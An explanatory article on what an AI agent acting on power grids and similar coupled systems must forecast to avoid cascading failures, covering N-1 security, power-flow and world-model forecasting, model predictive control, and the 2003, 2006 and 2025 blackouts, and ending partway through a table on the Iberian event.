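# Anticipating cascading physical consequences before an AI agent acts on coupled systems

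## What an agent must predict before acting on a coupled system

Power grids, water networks and the cooling plants of large buildings are coupled systems, meaning that a physical change in one part alters conditions in others. An agent is software that observes such a system, chooses actions, and either carries them out or proposes them to an operator. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) found that electric utilities mostly use AI for more modest tasks, such as forecasting demand and ranking maintenance work. Opening a circuit breaker or closing a valve is harder than forecasting demand because the agent has to know what the action will do before it acts, and some actions cannot be undone. One expert told Wilden that few utilities would be able to trace afterwards which data an AI system had used or why it had acted as it did.

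The outcome to fear most is a cascade, in which each failure puts stress on other parts and causes the next. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, defines a cascade as an uncontrolled, successive loss of equipment after an incident at any location, spreading beyond the area that studies marked out in advance (ps-wiki, *Cascading*). A cascade in this sense is partly a failure of forecasting. The definition does not exclude incidents caused by the agent itself.

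### Why the effect appears elsewhere and later

As the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force explained in *August 14th Blackout* (2004), alternating current divides among all connected paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, the opposition each path offers to the current. Devices that can force power down a chosen line cost too much for general use. Opening one breaker therefore changes the flow on every parallel path, including lines that belong to another company. Water in a looped pipe network also divides among the open routes, so closing a valve can lower the pressure in streets that its own pipe does not serve. When one chiller in a cooling plant stops, its share of the heat falls on the others.

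The flow shifts almost at once, but the damage often comes later. An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags, and may eventually get close enough to trees to short-circuit. Because this takes time, operators commonly give a line one rating for normal conditions and a higher one for emergencies. Other failures can happen much faster. The Task Force estimated that a grid can lose stability in anything from a few cycles, each a sixtieth of a second, to minutes. In a building, the walls and chilled water store enough cold to hide a cooling shortfall for a while. Normal meter readings a moment after an agent acts are therefore little evidence that the action was safe.

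Protective relays can then turn a gradual overload into a sudden disconnection. A relay measures current, voltage or frequency and signals a breaker to disconnect, or "trip", the equipment when the measurement passes a set limit. *A network approach for power grid robustness against cascading failures* (2015) uses a simple model in which a line trips the moment its load exceeds its capacity. Its power moves to other lines, any that are now overloaded also trip, and this repeats until no overloaded line remains. Real relays have time delays and more conditions, but a rise from 99% to 101% of the trip limit can still soon take a line from carrying its full flow to carrying none. Close to the limit, a forecast with a two percent error can therefore be wrong about whether the line trips and what happens afterward.

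### Three lines and 180 megawatts

Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 100 megawatts (MW), together carry 180 MW from power stations to a city, so each carries 60 MW. An agent proposes to take one line out of service for repair.

An agent that checks only the next state can approve an action that lets a single later fault cause a blackout. Here, the two remaining lines would carry 90 MW each, which is within their rating, so the action would pass the check. But if lightning then knocks out one of those lines, all 180 MW moves to the other, protection disconnects it, and the city loses its whole supply.

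| Lines in service | Flow on each | Flow after losing one more line | N-1 criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 MW | 90 MW on each of two lines | met |
| 2 | 90 MW | 180 MW on the last line | violated |

The N-1 criterion requires a grid to withstand the loss of any single element without a cascade. For *n* equal lines of rating *C*, the largest transfer that satisfies it is (*n* − 1)*C*, because the remaining lines must be able to carry the full transfer if one fails. This secure limit is 200 MW with three lines and 100 MW with two, so the agent's proposal halves it, even though no line would exceed its rating. The repair can go ahead only after someone cuts the transfer by 80 MW, for instance by raising the output of generators on the city's side.

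The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) defines an "alert state" as one in which every value is within limits, but some failure on the operator's list would exceed what the available remedies can handle. The agent would leave the grid in this state. A line may carry a "transitory admissible overload", which the United Kingdom's retained text of *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) describes as an overload for a limited period that does no physical damage. Two lines could therefore have been enough if the last line had been able to carry 180 MW for ten minutes and a city generator had been able to supply 80 MW within five, but the forecast would then have to include the remedy as well as the fault.

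The same regulation lifts the N-1 requirement during switching sequences and while operators prepare and activate a remedy. This is sensible for people who switch a few times a shift, but an agent that switches often would spend more of its time exempt from the requirement. Its designers would do well to consider whether the exception should apply to it.

The arithmetic is also easier than usual here because the lines are equal. An agent has to calculate the flow on each line, because one line can overload even when the lines have enough spare capacity in total. If one of the two remaining lines had half the impedance of the other, it would carry two thirds of the power, or 120 MW, which is over its rating, while the other line carried 60 MW.

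### What a forecast needs, and how it fails

To predict the harm in the three-line case, an agent needs the current state of the system, equations for how that state changes (or a learned substitute), the protection settings, the behaviour of other actors, and a forecast horizon long enough to include the harm. Any one of these can be wrong even when the other four are right.

An agent first needs an accurate picture of the system's present state. If one of the three lines is already out but the agent's data still list it as in service, the agent will forecast that removing another leaves 90 MW on each of two lines, when the real result will be 180 MW on one. Operators guard against this with state estimation, which reconstructs a system's present condition from incomplete and noisy measurements. The European Commission also requires them to exchange live data with their neighbours on flows,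 voltages and the actual connections inside substations. Those connections are easy to get wrong. *An Algorithmic Approach for Identifying Critical Distance Relays for Transient Stability Studies* (Vakili, Khorsand and colleagues, 2020) simulated the same substation fault in two models of a small grid. One included the individual breakers, while the other merged each substation into a single point, as is common practice at utilities. Because the merged model left out the breakers, every line at the faulted point opened and a generator separated from the grid. The generator behaved differently in the model that included them.

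Equations can give wrong predictions because they leave things out. DC power flow, a popular shortcut, replaces the full calculation of how electricity divides among the lines with a linear approximation. *The Impact of the Topology on Cascading Failures in Electric Power Grids* (2014) reports that this makes the calculation seven to ten times faster, with an average error per line of up to 5%. A 5% error is harmless when a 100 MW line carries 60 MW, but at 97 MW it can change the prediction of whether the line trips.

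A worse omission is time itself. Power flow describes a grid that has settled, and a grid swings before it settles. Schäfer, Witthaut and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamically induced cascading failures in supply networks*, modelled the swing by treating each power station or city as a rotating machine:

$$I_i\,\frac{d\omega_i}{dt} = P_i - \gamma_i\,\omega_i + \sum_j K_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

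Here θᵢ is the angle of machine *i*, ωᵢ its speed relative to the grid's nominal frequency, Iᵢ its inertia, Pᵢ the power it feeds in (negative for a consumer), γᵢ the damping, and Kᵢⱼ the strength of the line between machines *i* and *j*. The flow on that line is Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ). An ordinary check solves for the steady-state angles and calculates the flows from them.

The test grid had two producers, three consumers and seven lines, and a line tripped when its flow exceeded 60% of K. The researchers removed one line. In the new settled state, every remaining flow was below its limit, so the grid passed the usual static test. But in the full simulation, the flows overshot on their way to that state. About one second after the removal, a second line exceeded its limit and tripped, and others followed until the whole grid had disconnected. This shows that a correct steady-state forecast can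 miss a cascade that starts before the grid settles. The result is not an estimate of how often real grids fail, because the network is tiny and its lines trip without delay, whereas a real conductor can withstand a second of excess heat. The model also holds voltage constant, so it cannot reveal voltage problems.

Protection settings are the part most likely to be missing from an agent's model. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reports simulations on test grids in which power plants absorb reactive power, the component of alternating current that supports voltage. This absorption holds the local voltage down, so when a relay disconnects a plant for overvoltage, the voltage at its neighbours rises further. With the relays in the model, the worst events on three grids tripped 11, 4 and 17 plants. Without them, only 3, 1 and 1 plants reached the condition that would have tripped a relay, and no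 cascade appeared. Delaying the relays by 0.2 seconds cut the largest cascade from 17 trips to 6 but had little effect on the other grids. An agent therefore needs to know the relays' delay as well as their voltage limit, and cannot assume that a rule of thumb from one network will hold on another.

Getting relay settings is as much a clerical problem as a scientific one. A distance relay, one of the most common types on a grid, uses voltage and current to estimate how far along a line a fault is. Vakili and colleagues note that stability studies usually omit these relays because commercial software cannot hold thousands of them and engineers keep changing the settings. On a model of the western North American grid with 18,347 lines, they altered the reach of two relays and shifted their time delays by 0.05 seconds. The same line fault then produced visibly different generator motion. They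 propose simulating the grid without distance relays, finding the lines where a relay would have acted, adding those relays, and repeating until no new ones turn up. In their case studies, the relays selected this way were enough for an accurate result, so far fewer settings need to be kept current.

Some faults do not appear in any settings file. *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2022) describes a relay that should trip only when current is excessive and flows in a particular direction. If the directional contact is stuck, the relay trips on any excessive current, but the fault goes unnoticed until a disturbance causes such a current. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (2021) explains that a relay with a hidden fault misoperates only when the disturbance is nearby, typically on adjacent lines or substations. An agent could therefore at least test its plan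 against an incorrect trip on an adjacent line or substation.

Other actors include neighbouring operators, automatic controllers, customers and, increasingly, other agents. In the three-line example, two agents might each plan to take a different line out of service. Both would forecast 90 MW on each of the two remaining lines, but together they would leave 180 MW on one. The European Commission requires operators to assess, together with those affected, a remedy's effects inside and outside their own area, and to report changes in protection settings on cross-border lines without delay. These duties address the kind of gap behind the switching error that split the European grid in 2006. People under pressure are harder to model than relays, and *The Risk of Hidden Failures* lists operator stress among the interactions that spread a cascade.

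The prediction must also cover enough time for a line to sag, in steps short enough to capture a swing that lasts a second. Schäfer and colleagues point out that large blackouts have unfolded over dozens of minutes while individual overloads followed one another within seconds. European operators must run contingency analysis, a simulation of each failure on their list, at least every 15 minutes. They must study dynamic stability at least once a year, and more often where stability is the tighter limit. An agent acting every minute would be relying on analyses designed for less frequent action.

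A longer forecast alone would not have revealed the danger in the three-line plan, though. A week-long forecast of the expected future could still show two lines at a steady 90 MW. The harm occurs if something else fails, so the agent must also forecast what would happen after other failures. For the western grid, checking a single proposed action against the loss of each line takes 18,347 forecasts, and checking it against the loss of each pair of lines takes about 168 million.

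### Simulators, learned world models and surrogates

An explicit simulator is a program that computes a system's behaviour from written physical equations and a description of its equipment. A learned world model is fitted to data, and predicts the next states of a system from its present state and a proposed action. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, give a general form, shown here without its terms for rewards:

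$$p_\theta(z_{t+1:t+H} \mid h_t,\ a_{t:t+H-1})$$

This is the probability of the states *z* over the next *H* steps, given the history *h* of observations and actions up to time *t* and the planned actions *a*. The parameters θ come from training. A surrogate is a model trained to reproduce a simulator's output faster than the simulator computes it.

Definitions of "world model" vary. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) includes written equations and physics simulators as well as learned models. For an agent on a power grid, it is more useful to keep learned models separate, because they fail in different ways from equations and simulators.

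The best argument for explicit simulators is that known physics holds in states that have never occurred. A simulator can calculate the 180 MW on the last line from the laws of circuits, without any record of that line operating alone. A model trained on years of operation with two or three lines in service has data about 60 MW and 90 MW per line, and must extrapolate to 180 MW. Large failures are rare, so learned models will usually have to extrapolate to predict them. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 200 works on world models and concludes that current ones sample from patterns in their training data and do not solve physical laws. It also finds that only 6 of 163 implementations let a user query the state of objects or physical parameters while the model runs. The reviewed works mostly concern video, driving and robotics. A learned grid model that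 outputs line flows in megawatts does give users physical quantities, but it still predicts them from patterns in its training data without solving physical laws.

When an agent must check thousands of branches before each action, a fast approximation may be the only forecast that arrives in time. A model fitted to measurements can also capture behaviour that a simulator omits because its builders didn't know about it, such as how a particular building leaks heat, how customers respond to a hot afternoon, or how a relay behaves when its documented setting is out of date. But the behaviour must appear in the data, and data from a relay that has never tripped don't show how it trips.

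Ross, Drygala and colleagues (2025) offer some theory on when such learning can work in *When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* They studied when a short history of compressed snapshots of a physical system determines the next one. Their models learned from data on heat, waves, a chaotic equation and the flow of a fluid past a cylinder. This is encouraging for coupled systems, where a single snapshot rarely includes everything and the recent past can fill in some of the rest. However, none of the test systems has anything like a relay, which causes the sudden disconnections that make a cascade.

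A surrogate is as fast as a learned model but, unlike a learned model, it generally misses behaviour that nobody wrote into the simulator. If the simulator lacks overvoltage relays, the surrogate will predict that the 17 plants stay connected. It can also make errors of its own when a state is out of distribution, meaning unlike its training data. However, its developers can generate training examples of disasters at will, which no operator of a real grid can do.

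### Turning a forecast into a choice

A model of any of these kinds only predicts. As Zhang and colleagues stress, it becomes a controller when something uses the predictions to choose actions. The standard way to do so is model predictive control (MPC): plan several steps ahead with a model, carry out the first step, then measure and plan again. In its basic form, the controller solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)+V(x_H)$$

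subject to

$$x_0=\hat{x}(t),\qquad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\qquad x_k\in\mathcal{X},\qquad u_k\in\mathcal{U}$$

The symbols have plain meanings:

- *H* is the horizon, the number of steps in the plan, and *k* counts them.
- *x*ₖ is the predicted state at step *k*, such as line flows or room temperatures, and *u*ₖ is the action at that step.
- ℓ is the cost of one step, for example fuel burned or discomfort caused. *V* is a cost on the final state, standing in for everything after the horizon.
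- x̂(*t*) is the estimate of the state at the present time *t*, from which the plan starts.
- *f* is the dynamics, the rule that gives the next state. It may be a simulator, a learned world model or a surrogate.
- 𝒳 is the set of permitted states and 𝒰 the set of possible actions. These are the constraints.

If "no line above 100 MW" is the only constraint on the state, the controller can open the line at once. The N-1 criterion also requires that, for every element *c* on a list of possible failures, the state after the loss of *c* lies in 𝒳. The controller must then lower the transfer to 100 MW before it opens anything. If the generators can shift 20 MW per step, that takes four steps, and the line opens in the fifth. A controller with a three-step horizon would count the expense of moving the generators but not the benefit of the repair, so it would leave the line in service. Here the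 short horizon only prevents the repair, but without the N-1 constraint it would not have stopped the controller from opening the line at once, which is dangerous.

When *f* is learned, predictions become less accurate over a long horizon because each predicted state feeds the next prediction and errors accumulate. Wang, Cheng and colleagues list short-horizon prediction, uncertainty estimates and continual grounding in real experience among the practical requirements for such models. PETS, an established method, trains several models on the same data and samples many possible trajectories from them. According to *Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026), this incorporates the uncertainty into the plan.

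Replanning can correct many prediction errors, but only if they are detected before the damage is done. If a room warms faster than the model predicted, the next measurement reveals the error and the next plan allows for it. In the five-node grid, however, the second line tripped about a second after the first, so a controller that replans every minute would take its next measurement after the grid had blacked out. The basic formula also doesn't guarantee that an acceptable plan will still exist at the next step, so predictive safety filters have to add that guarantee.

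## The 2003 and 2006 blackouts: grid operators acting without a valid forecast

On the evening of 4 November 2006, operators in northern Germany switched equipment in a substation to relieve a heavily loaded line. Nobody had simulated the step first. The switching raised the load instead, the line tripped, and less than twenty seconds later the grid of continental Europe had split into three. In Ohio on 14 August 2003, a grid coordinator had simulation tools, but for most of the afternoon they either gave no result or worked from an outdated list of lines. Software that simulates every action before taking it would have addressed the German failure, but in Ohio it would have worked from the same wrong data.

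### A line switched off for a ship

A shipyard asked E.ON Netz, which ran the local grid, to switch off both circuits of the 380-kilovolt Conneforde–Diele line while a cruise ship passed down the river Ems to the North Sea. UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, from the association of continental grid operators, describes careful preparation for the original time, 01:00 on 5 November. E.ON Netz and its neighbours, RWE TSO in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, checked the N-1 criterion and agreed to cut the trading capacity between the two countries for those hours.

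Around noon on 3 November the shipyard asked to bring the switching forward by three hours, and most of the preparation no longer applied. Auction rules no longer allowed a cut in trading capacity for the new time. E.ON Netz left the switching out of the forecast file it sent to other operators that evening, and told its two neighbours about the change only at 19:00 on the day of the switching. UCTE's account is inconsistent about what E.ON Netz checked before agreeing. The chronology describes a new analysis that found no violation, but the chapter on causes mentions only an estimate from experience.

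At 21:29 on 4 November, E.ON Netz calculated the power flow and found every value within its limit. Staff then assumed, without calculating it, that the grid would still meet the N-1 criterion with the line out, and they opened the line's two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39. UCTE's investigators later ran that calculation on a snapshot of the grid from 21:30. They found that losing either the Bechterdissen–Elsen or the Elsen–Twistetal line would have pushed the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line past its trip setting. E.ON Netz received warnings of high flow on those first two lines at 21:39.

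RWE TSO had run an N-1 analysis at 21:30 and found its grid heavily loaded but secure. The analysis left out failures inside E.ON Netz's grid, and UCTE's rules did not yet define how much of a neighbour's grid an operator had to include. Most UCTE operators ran N-1 analyses at regular intervals, but E.ON Netz did not, and its control centre had no tool to run them automatically.

### Two trip settings on one line

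The Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line connected E.ON Netz's grid to RWE TSO's, and each company had its own protection settings at its own end.

| | Landesbergen end (E.ON Netz) | Wehrendorf end (RWE TSO) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal capacity | 2,000 A | 2,000 A |
| Warning | 1,000 A and 2,000 A | 1,795 A |
| Highest accepted current | 2,550 A for up to an hour | 1,995 A |
| Trip | 3,000 A | 2,100 A |

A trip at either end takes the line out of service, so the real limit was 2,100 A. Anyone working from the Landesbergen figures would have overestimated it by 900 A. E.ON Netz said its dispatchers did not know the Wehrendorf settings. RWE TSO said it had supplied them, most recently in 2003, and had repeated them by phone that evening. According to *The lessons to be learned from the large disturbance* (2007), a report by the European energy regulators' group ERGEG, the trip value given on the phone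 was 1,990 A, which is closer to UCTE's figure for the highest accepted current than to the 2,100 A limit. ERGEG wanted simulation models to include the exact protection settings.

Opening the Conneforde–Diele line had added more than 600 MW to the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line, which now carried over 1,200 MW. Between 22:02 and 22:10 the flow rose by about another 130 MW, although no equipment had failed. Generation and trading schedules change around the hour, and UCTE traced about 70 MW of the rise to exchanges between Germany and the Netherlands and about 30 MW to power stations that had raised their output. It considered such variations normal at 22:00. A forecast made at 21:38 would have had to extend past 22:00 to include them.

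### How joining two busbars can raise a flow

At 22:08 RWE TSO phoned to ask for urgent action, and E.ON Netz decided to couple two busbars in the Landesbergen substation. A busbar is a conductor to which several lines connect, and coupling two of them lets power pass between their lines. The dispatchers expected the current towards Wehrendorf to fall by about 80 A. According to ERGEG, the company relied on a rule of thumb that a more closely meshed grid spreads its load more evenly. UCTE's *Interim Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* established that E.ON Netz simulated neither the opening of the line nor the coupling. UCTE's later simulation showed that the coupling raised the current by 67 A and the power flow from 1,225 to 1,274 MW.

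The rule can fail even in a network of four nodes. Suppose 100 MW travels from node 1 to node 4 by two paths, one through node 2 and one through node 3. Under the DC approximation, parallel routes share power in inverse proportion to their reactance, the main part of the impedance on a high-voltage line. Each path has a total reactance of 3, so each carries 50 MW. A switch then joins nodes 2 and 3. Power leaving node 1 now divides between line 1–2, with reactance 1, and line 1–3, with reactance 2, so line 1–2 carries two thirds of it.

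| Line | Reactance | Flow with nodes 2 and 3 apart | Flow with nodes 2 and 3 joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 50 MW | 66.7 MW |
| 2–4 | 2 | 50 MW | 33.3 MW |
| 1–3 | 2 | 50 MW | 33.3 MW |
| 3–4 | 1 | 50 MW | 66.7 MW |

The remaining 33.3 MW crosses the new connection from node 2 to node 3. If line 1–2 trips at 60 MW, the extra connection has caused the overload. For a transfer *P* and line reactances *x*, the flow on line 1–2 is

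$$P\,\frac{x_{13}+x_{34}}{x_{12}+x_{24}+x_{13}+x_{34}}\ \text{ before joining, and }\ P\,\frac{x_{13}}{x_{12}+x_{13}}\ \text{ after.}$$

It rises exactly when

$$x_{13}\,x_{24} > x_{12}\,x_{34}.$$

Here the products are 4 and 1. If the reactances were instead 1 for lines 1–2, 2–4 and 1–3, and 3 for line 3–4, the products would be 1 and 3, and the same switching would lower the flow on line 1–2 from 66.7 to 50 MW. Both networks have the same layout, so an operator cannot tell from the layout alone whether coupling will help. A real substation has more lines and no such simple formula, but an operator can find the answer with an ordinary power-flow calculation. UCTE's investigators correctly determined the direction of the change in flow from a snapshot taken ten minutes before the coupling.

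The line tripped at a recorded 2,120 A. In simulation, the coupling added 67 A, so the line was carrying roughly 2,050 A beforehand, about 50 A below the trip setting. The dispatchers' estimate was wrong by 147 A, which was about 7% of the current but about three times the remaining margin.

The coupling tripped the line, and an agent might propose this kind of step. UCTE nevertheless did not count the coupling as a cause of the disturbance, because the grid was already insecure. That is reasonable when assigning responsibility, since losing another line would also have tripped the same line.

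### Three grids in fifteen seconds

The line tripped at 22:10:13, two seconds after the coupling. Overloads then tripped one line after another southward through Germany. By 22:10:28 voltages were collapsing, generators in different regions were no longer turning in step, and the grid had separated into three areas.

The western area, from Portugal to part of Germany, lost about 9,000 MW of imports, and its frequency fell from 50 to about 49 hertz in eight seconds. The north-eastern area had a surplus of about 10,000 MW, and its frequency peaked at around 51.4 hertz. The south-eastern area was short by only about 800 MW and stayed near 49.7 hertz.

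In the west, operators and automatic devices disconnected about 17,000 MW of demand, and more than 15 million households lost power. The disconnected demand far exceeded the lost imports because about 10,900 MW of generation had also tripped. Much of that generation came from small wind and heat-and-power plants whose protection disconnected them at low frequency. A forecast of the split that left out those plants' protection settings would have underestimated the shortage by more than half.

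Operators reconnected the three areas within 38 minutes and restored normal conditions in under two hours. UCTE recommended that operators simulate failures outside their own areas, run N-1 analysis regularly, and link the results to their alarms. It also recommended that they prepare remedial actions in advance and use numerical simulation to check that the actions work.

### Ohio: tools that ran on the wrong grid

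The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The blackout began in the territory of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. MISO, a regional coordinator, was responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy's grid along with 36 other control areas.

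MISO had the software that E.ON Netz lacked. Its state estimator normally ran every five minutes, and its contingency analysis started from the result. A state estimator typically looks for the state *x* that best fits the measurements:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_x\sum_i\frac{\big(z_i-h_i(x)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here *z*ᵢ is a meter reading, *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the reading the grid model predicts for state *x*, and σᵢ is that meter's typical error. The predicted readings depend on which lines the model lists as in service. If one of the three equal lines in the earlier example is out of service, the meters show 90, 90 and 0 MW. A model that still lists all three as in service requires equal flows, so its best fit is 60 MW on each. That misses the readings by 30, 30 and 60 MW, far more than ordinary meter error. The estimator therefore gives a poor fit or no solution, and its users can see that something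 is wrong.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that this happened to MISO twice in one afternoon.

| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | A line in Indiana is already out | MISO's model lists the line as in service, and its estimator gives a poor fit |
| 13:07 | | MISO's analyses work when run by hand, but the automatic runs stay off |
| 13:31 | A generating unit near Cleveland, Eastlake 5, trips | FirstEnergy runs no contingency analysis |
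| 14:02 | The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio trips | MISO's model keeps the line in service |
| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO notices |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line trips | MISO sees an overload and phones FirstEnergy at 15:36 |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line trips | MISO's contingency analysis works again, run by hand |
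| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line trips and the cascade spreads | |

The first failure occurred because an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes while he looked for the fault, then fixed the fault and went to lunch without switching the trigger back on. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again because of the Stuart–Atlanta line, whose status MISO did not receive automatically. The line belonged to another utility, under another coordinator, PJM. At 15:09 a MISO operator wrongly said that the line was in service, and an engineer spent the next twenty minutes trying to make the estimator solve on that basis, until someone phoned PJM.

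MISO also used a simpler tool that monitored selected groups of lines, which failed without warning. After Harding–Chamberlin tripped, the tool still treated that line as available, so it did not predict that losing Hanna–Juniper would cause an overload. This is the worse fault for an automated agent because the software's answer looks normal.

FirstEnergy's alarm software also stalled while processing an event, and no separate alarm existed to report the failure. Technicians restarted a server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the system, but they did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through. The neighbouring utility American Electric Power (AEP) phoned at 14:32 and again at 15:19 to say that Star–South Canton had briefly tripped. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm and discounted the report.

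Like the German operator in 2006, FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analysis, and it ran none after losing Eastlake 5 or Harding–Chamberlin. According to the Task Force, the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures just before 15:05. Once Harding–Chamberlin was out, losing Hanna–Juniper as well would push another line above its emergency rating. A simulation with the right list of lines would have shown this at once. Reliability rules gave operators 30 minutes after the loss of Harding–Chamberlin to make the grid secure again, but Hanna–Juniper tripped after 26.

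Even perfect data on power flows would not have predicted the first trip, because Harding–Chamberlin was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it touched an overgrown tree. Hanna–Juniper and Star–South Canton also hit trees, at 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. A line's rating applies only when the space beneath it is clear, and power-flow models don't include trees. This is a good reason to simulate the loss of every line, including lightly loaded ones.

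### What a check before acting would have needed

E.ON Netz had more than a day to check the rescheduled opening of the line. A valid check would have needed the state of the neighbouring grids, the 2,100 A setting at Wehrendorf and the trading schedules for after 22:00. It would also have needed the layout of the Borken substation, where construction work had split the busbars and blocked flow from east to west. ERGEG concluded that an N-1 calculation could have shown that opening the line was not feasible.

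E.ON Netz had about two minutes to consider the coupling, enough for a single power-flow calculation. The calculation would have ruled out the coupling, but the line would still have been about 50 A from tripping, with no quick remedy. Changing the output of power stations took at least 15 minutes to arrange, so E.ON Netz had to start by about 21:55 to have an effect by 22:10. It had been receiving warnings since 21:39. ERGEG adds that it also had time to switch the Conneforde–Diele line back on. An agent that runs its simulator only when it has an action to propose would have missed this window. An agent also has to forecast the result of waiting, and repeat that forecast for as long as it waits.

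German rules required the operators to try measures with no direct cost, such as switching connections in a substation, before paying power stations to change their output. An agent that minimises cost would also tend to try these measures first, unless its forecast includes how long each remedy takes and what could fail in the meantime.

In Ohio, the check would have needed evidence that its inputs were current. Much of the correct information was available. FirstEnergy's computers sent accurate measurements to MISO and AEP all afternoon. When Harding–Chamberlin tripped, MISO received the change in breaker status, but its software did not connect the breakers to the line. An agent could compare the flows its model predicts with the latest measurements and record the age of every input. When a line's status is in doubt, it could run the estimator with the line in and with the line out, and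 keep the version that fits the measurements. For Stuart–Atlanta, this test could have replaced twenty minutes of failed attempts.

Bialek's *Why has it happened again?* traces both blackouts to the same underlying causes: each company looked after its own area, the companies exchanged too little live data, and nobody saw the whole grid. This fits Ohio well but explains less of what happened at Landesbergen, where RWE TSO had passed on its settings but a necessary calculation was not done.

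Doing nothing whenever its state estimate is missing or suspect would keep an agent from blind switching like the coupling at Landesbergen, but in Ohio somebody needed to act. The Task Force judged that by about 15:46 only disconnecting at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have averted the blackout, and even that may have been too late. Meanwhile, AEP and PJM were arranging a much smaller step, a 350 MW cut in power trades to relieve Star–South Canton, without knowing that Hanna–Juniper had already tripped. Later analysis showed that the cut would have done little, because most of the line's load was serving local customers.

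An agent in this position could test a remedy on every plausible version of the grid and carry it out if it helps in all of them. Uncertainty about the Stuart–Atlanta line did not have to delay a decision to disconnect customers, because the investigators found that the line made no significant difference to flows in FirstEnergy's area. The method fails when nobody suspects that a line is out, as with Harding–Chamberlin. It also requires somebody to decide in advance whether software may cut power to part of a city based on an uncertain forecast.

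## The 2025 Iberian blackout: remedies that raised the voltage

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. In the preceding half hour, operators had acted twice against oscillations in the grid. The oscillations stopped both times, but the actions also raised the voltage. If operators had forecast only whether the actions would calm the oscillations, they would have approved them. At Landesbergen in 2006, by contrast, the busbar coupling failed to relieve the line it was meant to relieve, so a forecast for that line alone would have been enough to rule it out.

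ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel to investigate the blackout. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls the event Europe's first overvoltage blackout. Generators disconnected because the voltage was too high, and each disconnection raised the voltage at others. The peninsula began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe only 22 seconds after the first large disconnection.

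### Why a lightly loaded line raises the voltage

Alternating current carries active power, measured in megawatts, which does useful work. It also carries reactive power, measured in megavolt-amperes reactive (Mvar), which moves back and forth as electric and magnetic fields build and collapse in each cycle. By convention, capacitors produce reactive power and coils absorb it. A surplus raises the voltage and a shortage lowers it. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so equipment in or near Andalusia has to absorb a surplus there.

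A transmission line does both. Its conductors act as a capacitor, whose output depends on the voltage and hardly varies with the load. The magnetic field around them absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of the current. For a line with reactance *X* and susceptance *B* (a measure of its capacitance), carrying *P* megawatts at *V* kilovolts, the net absorption is roughly

$$Q = X\left(\frac{P}{V}\right)^2 - B\,V^2$$

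A 200 km line at 400 kV might have a reactance of 60 ohms and a susceptance of 0.0008 siemens. Its capacitance produces 0.0008 × 400² = 128 Mvar at any load. At 600 MW its magnetic field absorbs 60 × (600/400)² = 135 Mvar, so the line absorbs 7 Mvar net. At 300 MW the field absorbs a quarter as much, about 34 Mvar, so the line produces 94 Mvar net.

Now suppose an operator reconnects an identical line beside the one carrying 600 MW, and then cuts the total transfer to 400 MW.

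| Lines and total transfer | Produced | Absorbed | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line, 600 MW | 128 Mvar | 135 Mvar | absorbs 7 Mvar |
| Two lines, 600 MW | 256 Mvar | 68 Mvar | produces 188 Mvar |
| Two lines, 400 MW | 256 Mvar | 30 Mvar | produces 226 Mvar |

Both steps raise the voltage, and reconnecting the line accounts for most of the change. An ordinary AC power flow would show this. An agent that screened its actions with DC power flow, the faster approximation, would forecast no change in voltage, because DC power flow holds every voltage at its nominal value and leaves out reactive power.

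High voltage also reinforces itself. At 420 kV, the line carrying 300 MW would produce about 110 Mvar of reactive power instead of 94. Operators counter a surplus with shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Once connected, these absorb more as the voltage rises.

### The measures against the oscillations

The first oscillation ran from 12:03 to 12:08 at 0.63 hertz. Bialek, in *Iberian blackout*, attributes it to malfunctioning controls at a solar plant. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe at 0.21 hertz. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, reports that the power exchanged with France varied by 1,480 MW from peak to peak. A swing like this can grow until generators lose synchronism, so operators had good reason to respond.

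The Spanish and French operators followed a protocol they had agreed in advance. In the swing equation given earlier, reconnecting lines increases the strength *K* of the ties between machines, and cutting exports narrows the angle between them. Both changes strengthen the force that pulls the machines back into step.

| Measure | Purpose | Effect on voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect ten or eleven lines | Tie generators together more firmly | Raises it |
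| Cut exports to France by 800 MW, later by 500 MW | Reduce the load on long lines | Raises it |
| Hold the direct-current link to France at fixed power | Stop its flow from following the swings | Little direct effect |
| Disconnect shunt reactors | Support the voltage when it dipped | Raises it |

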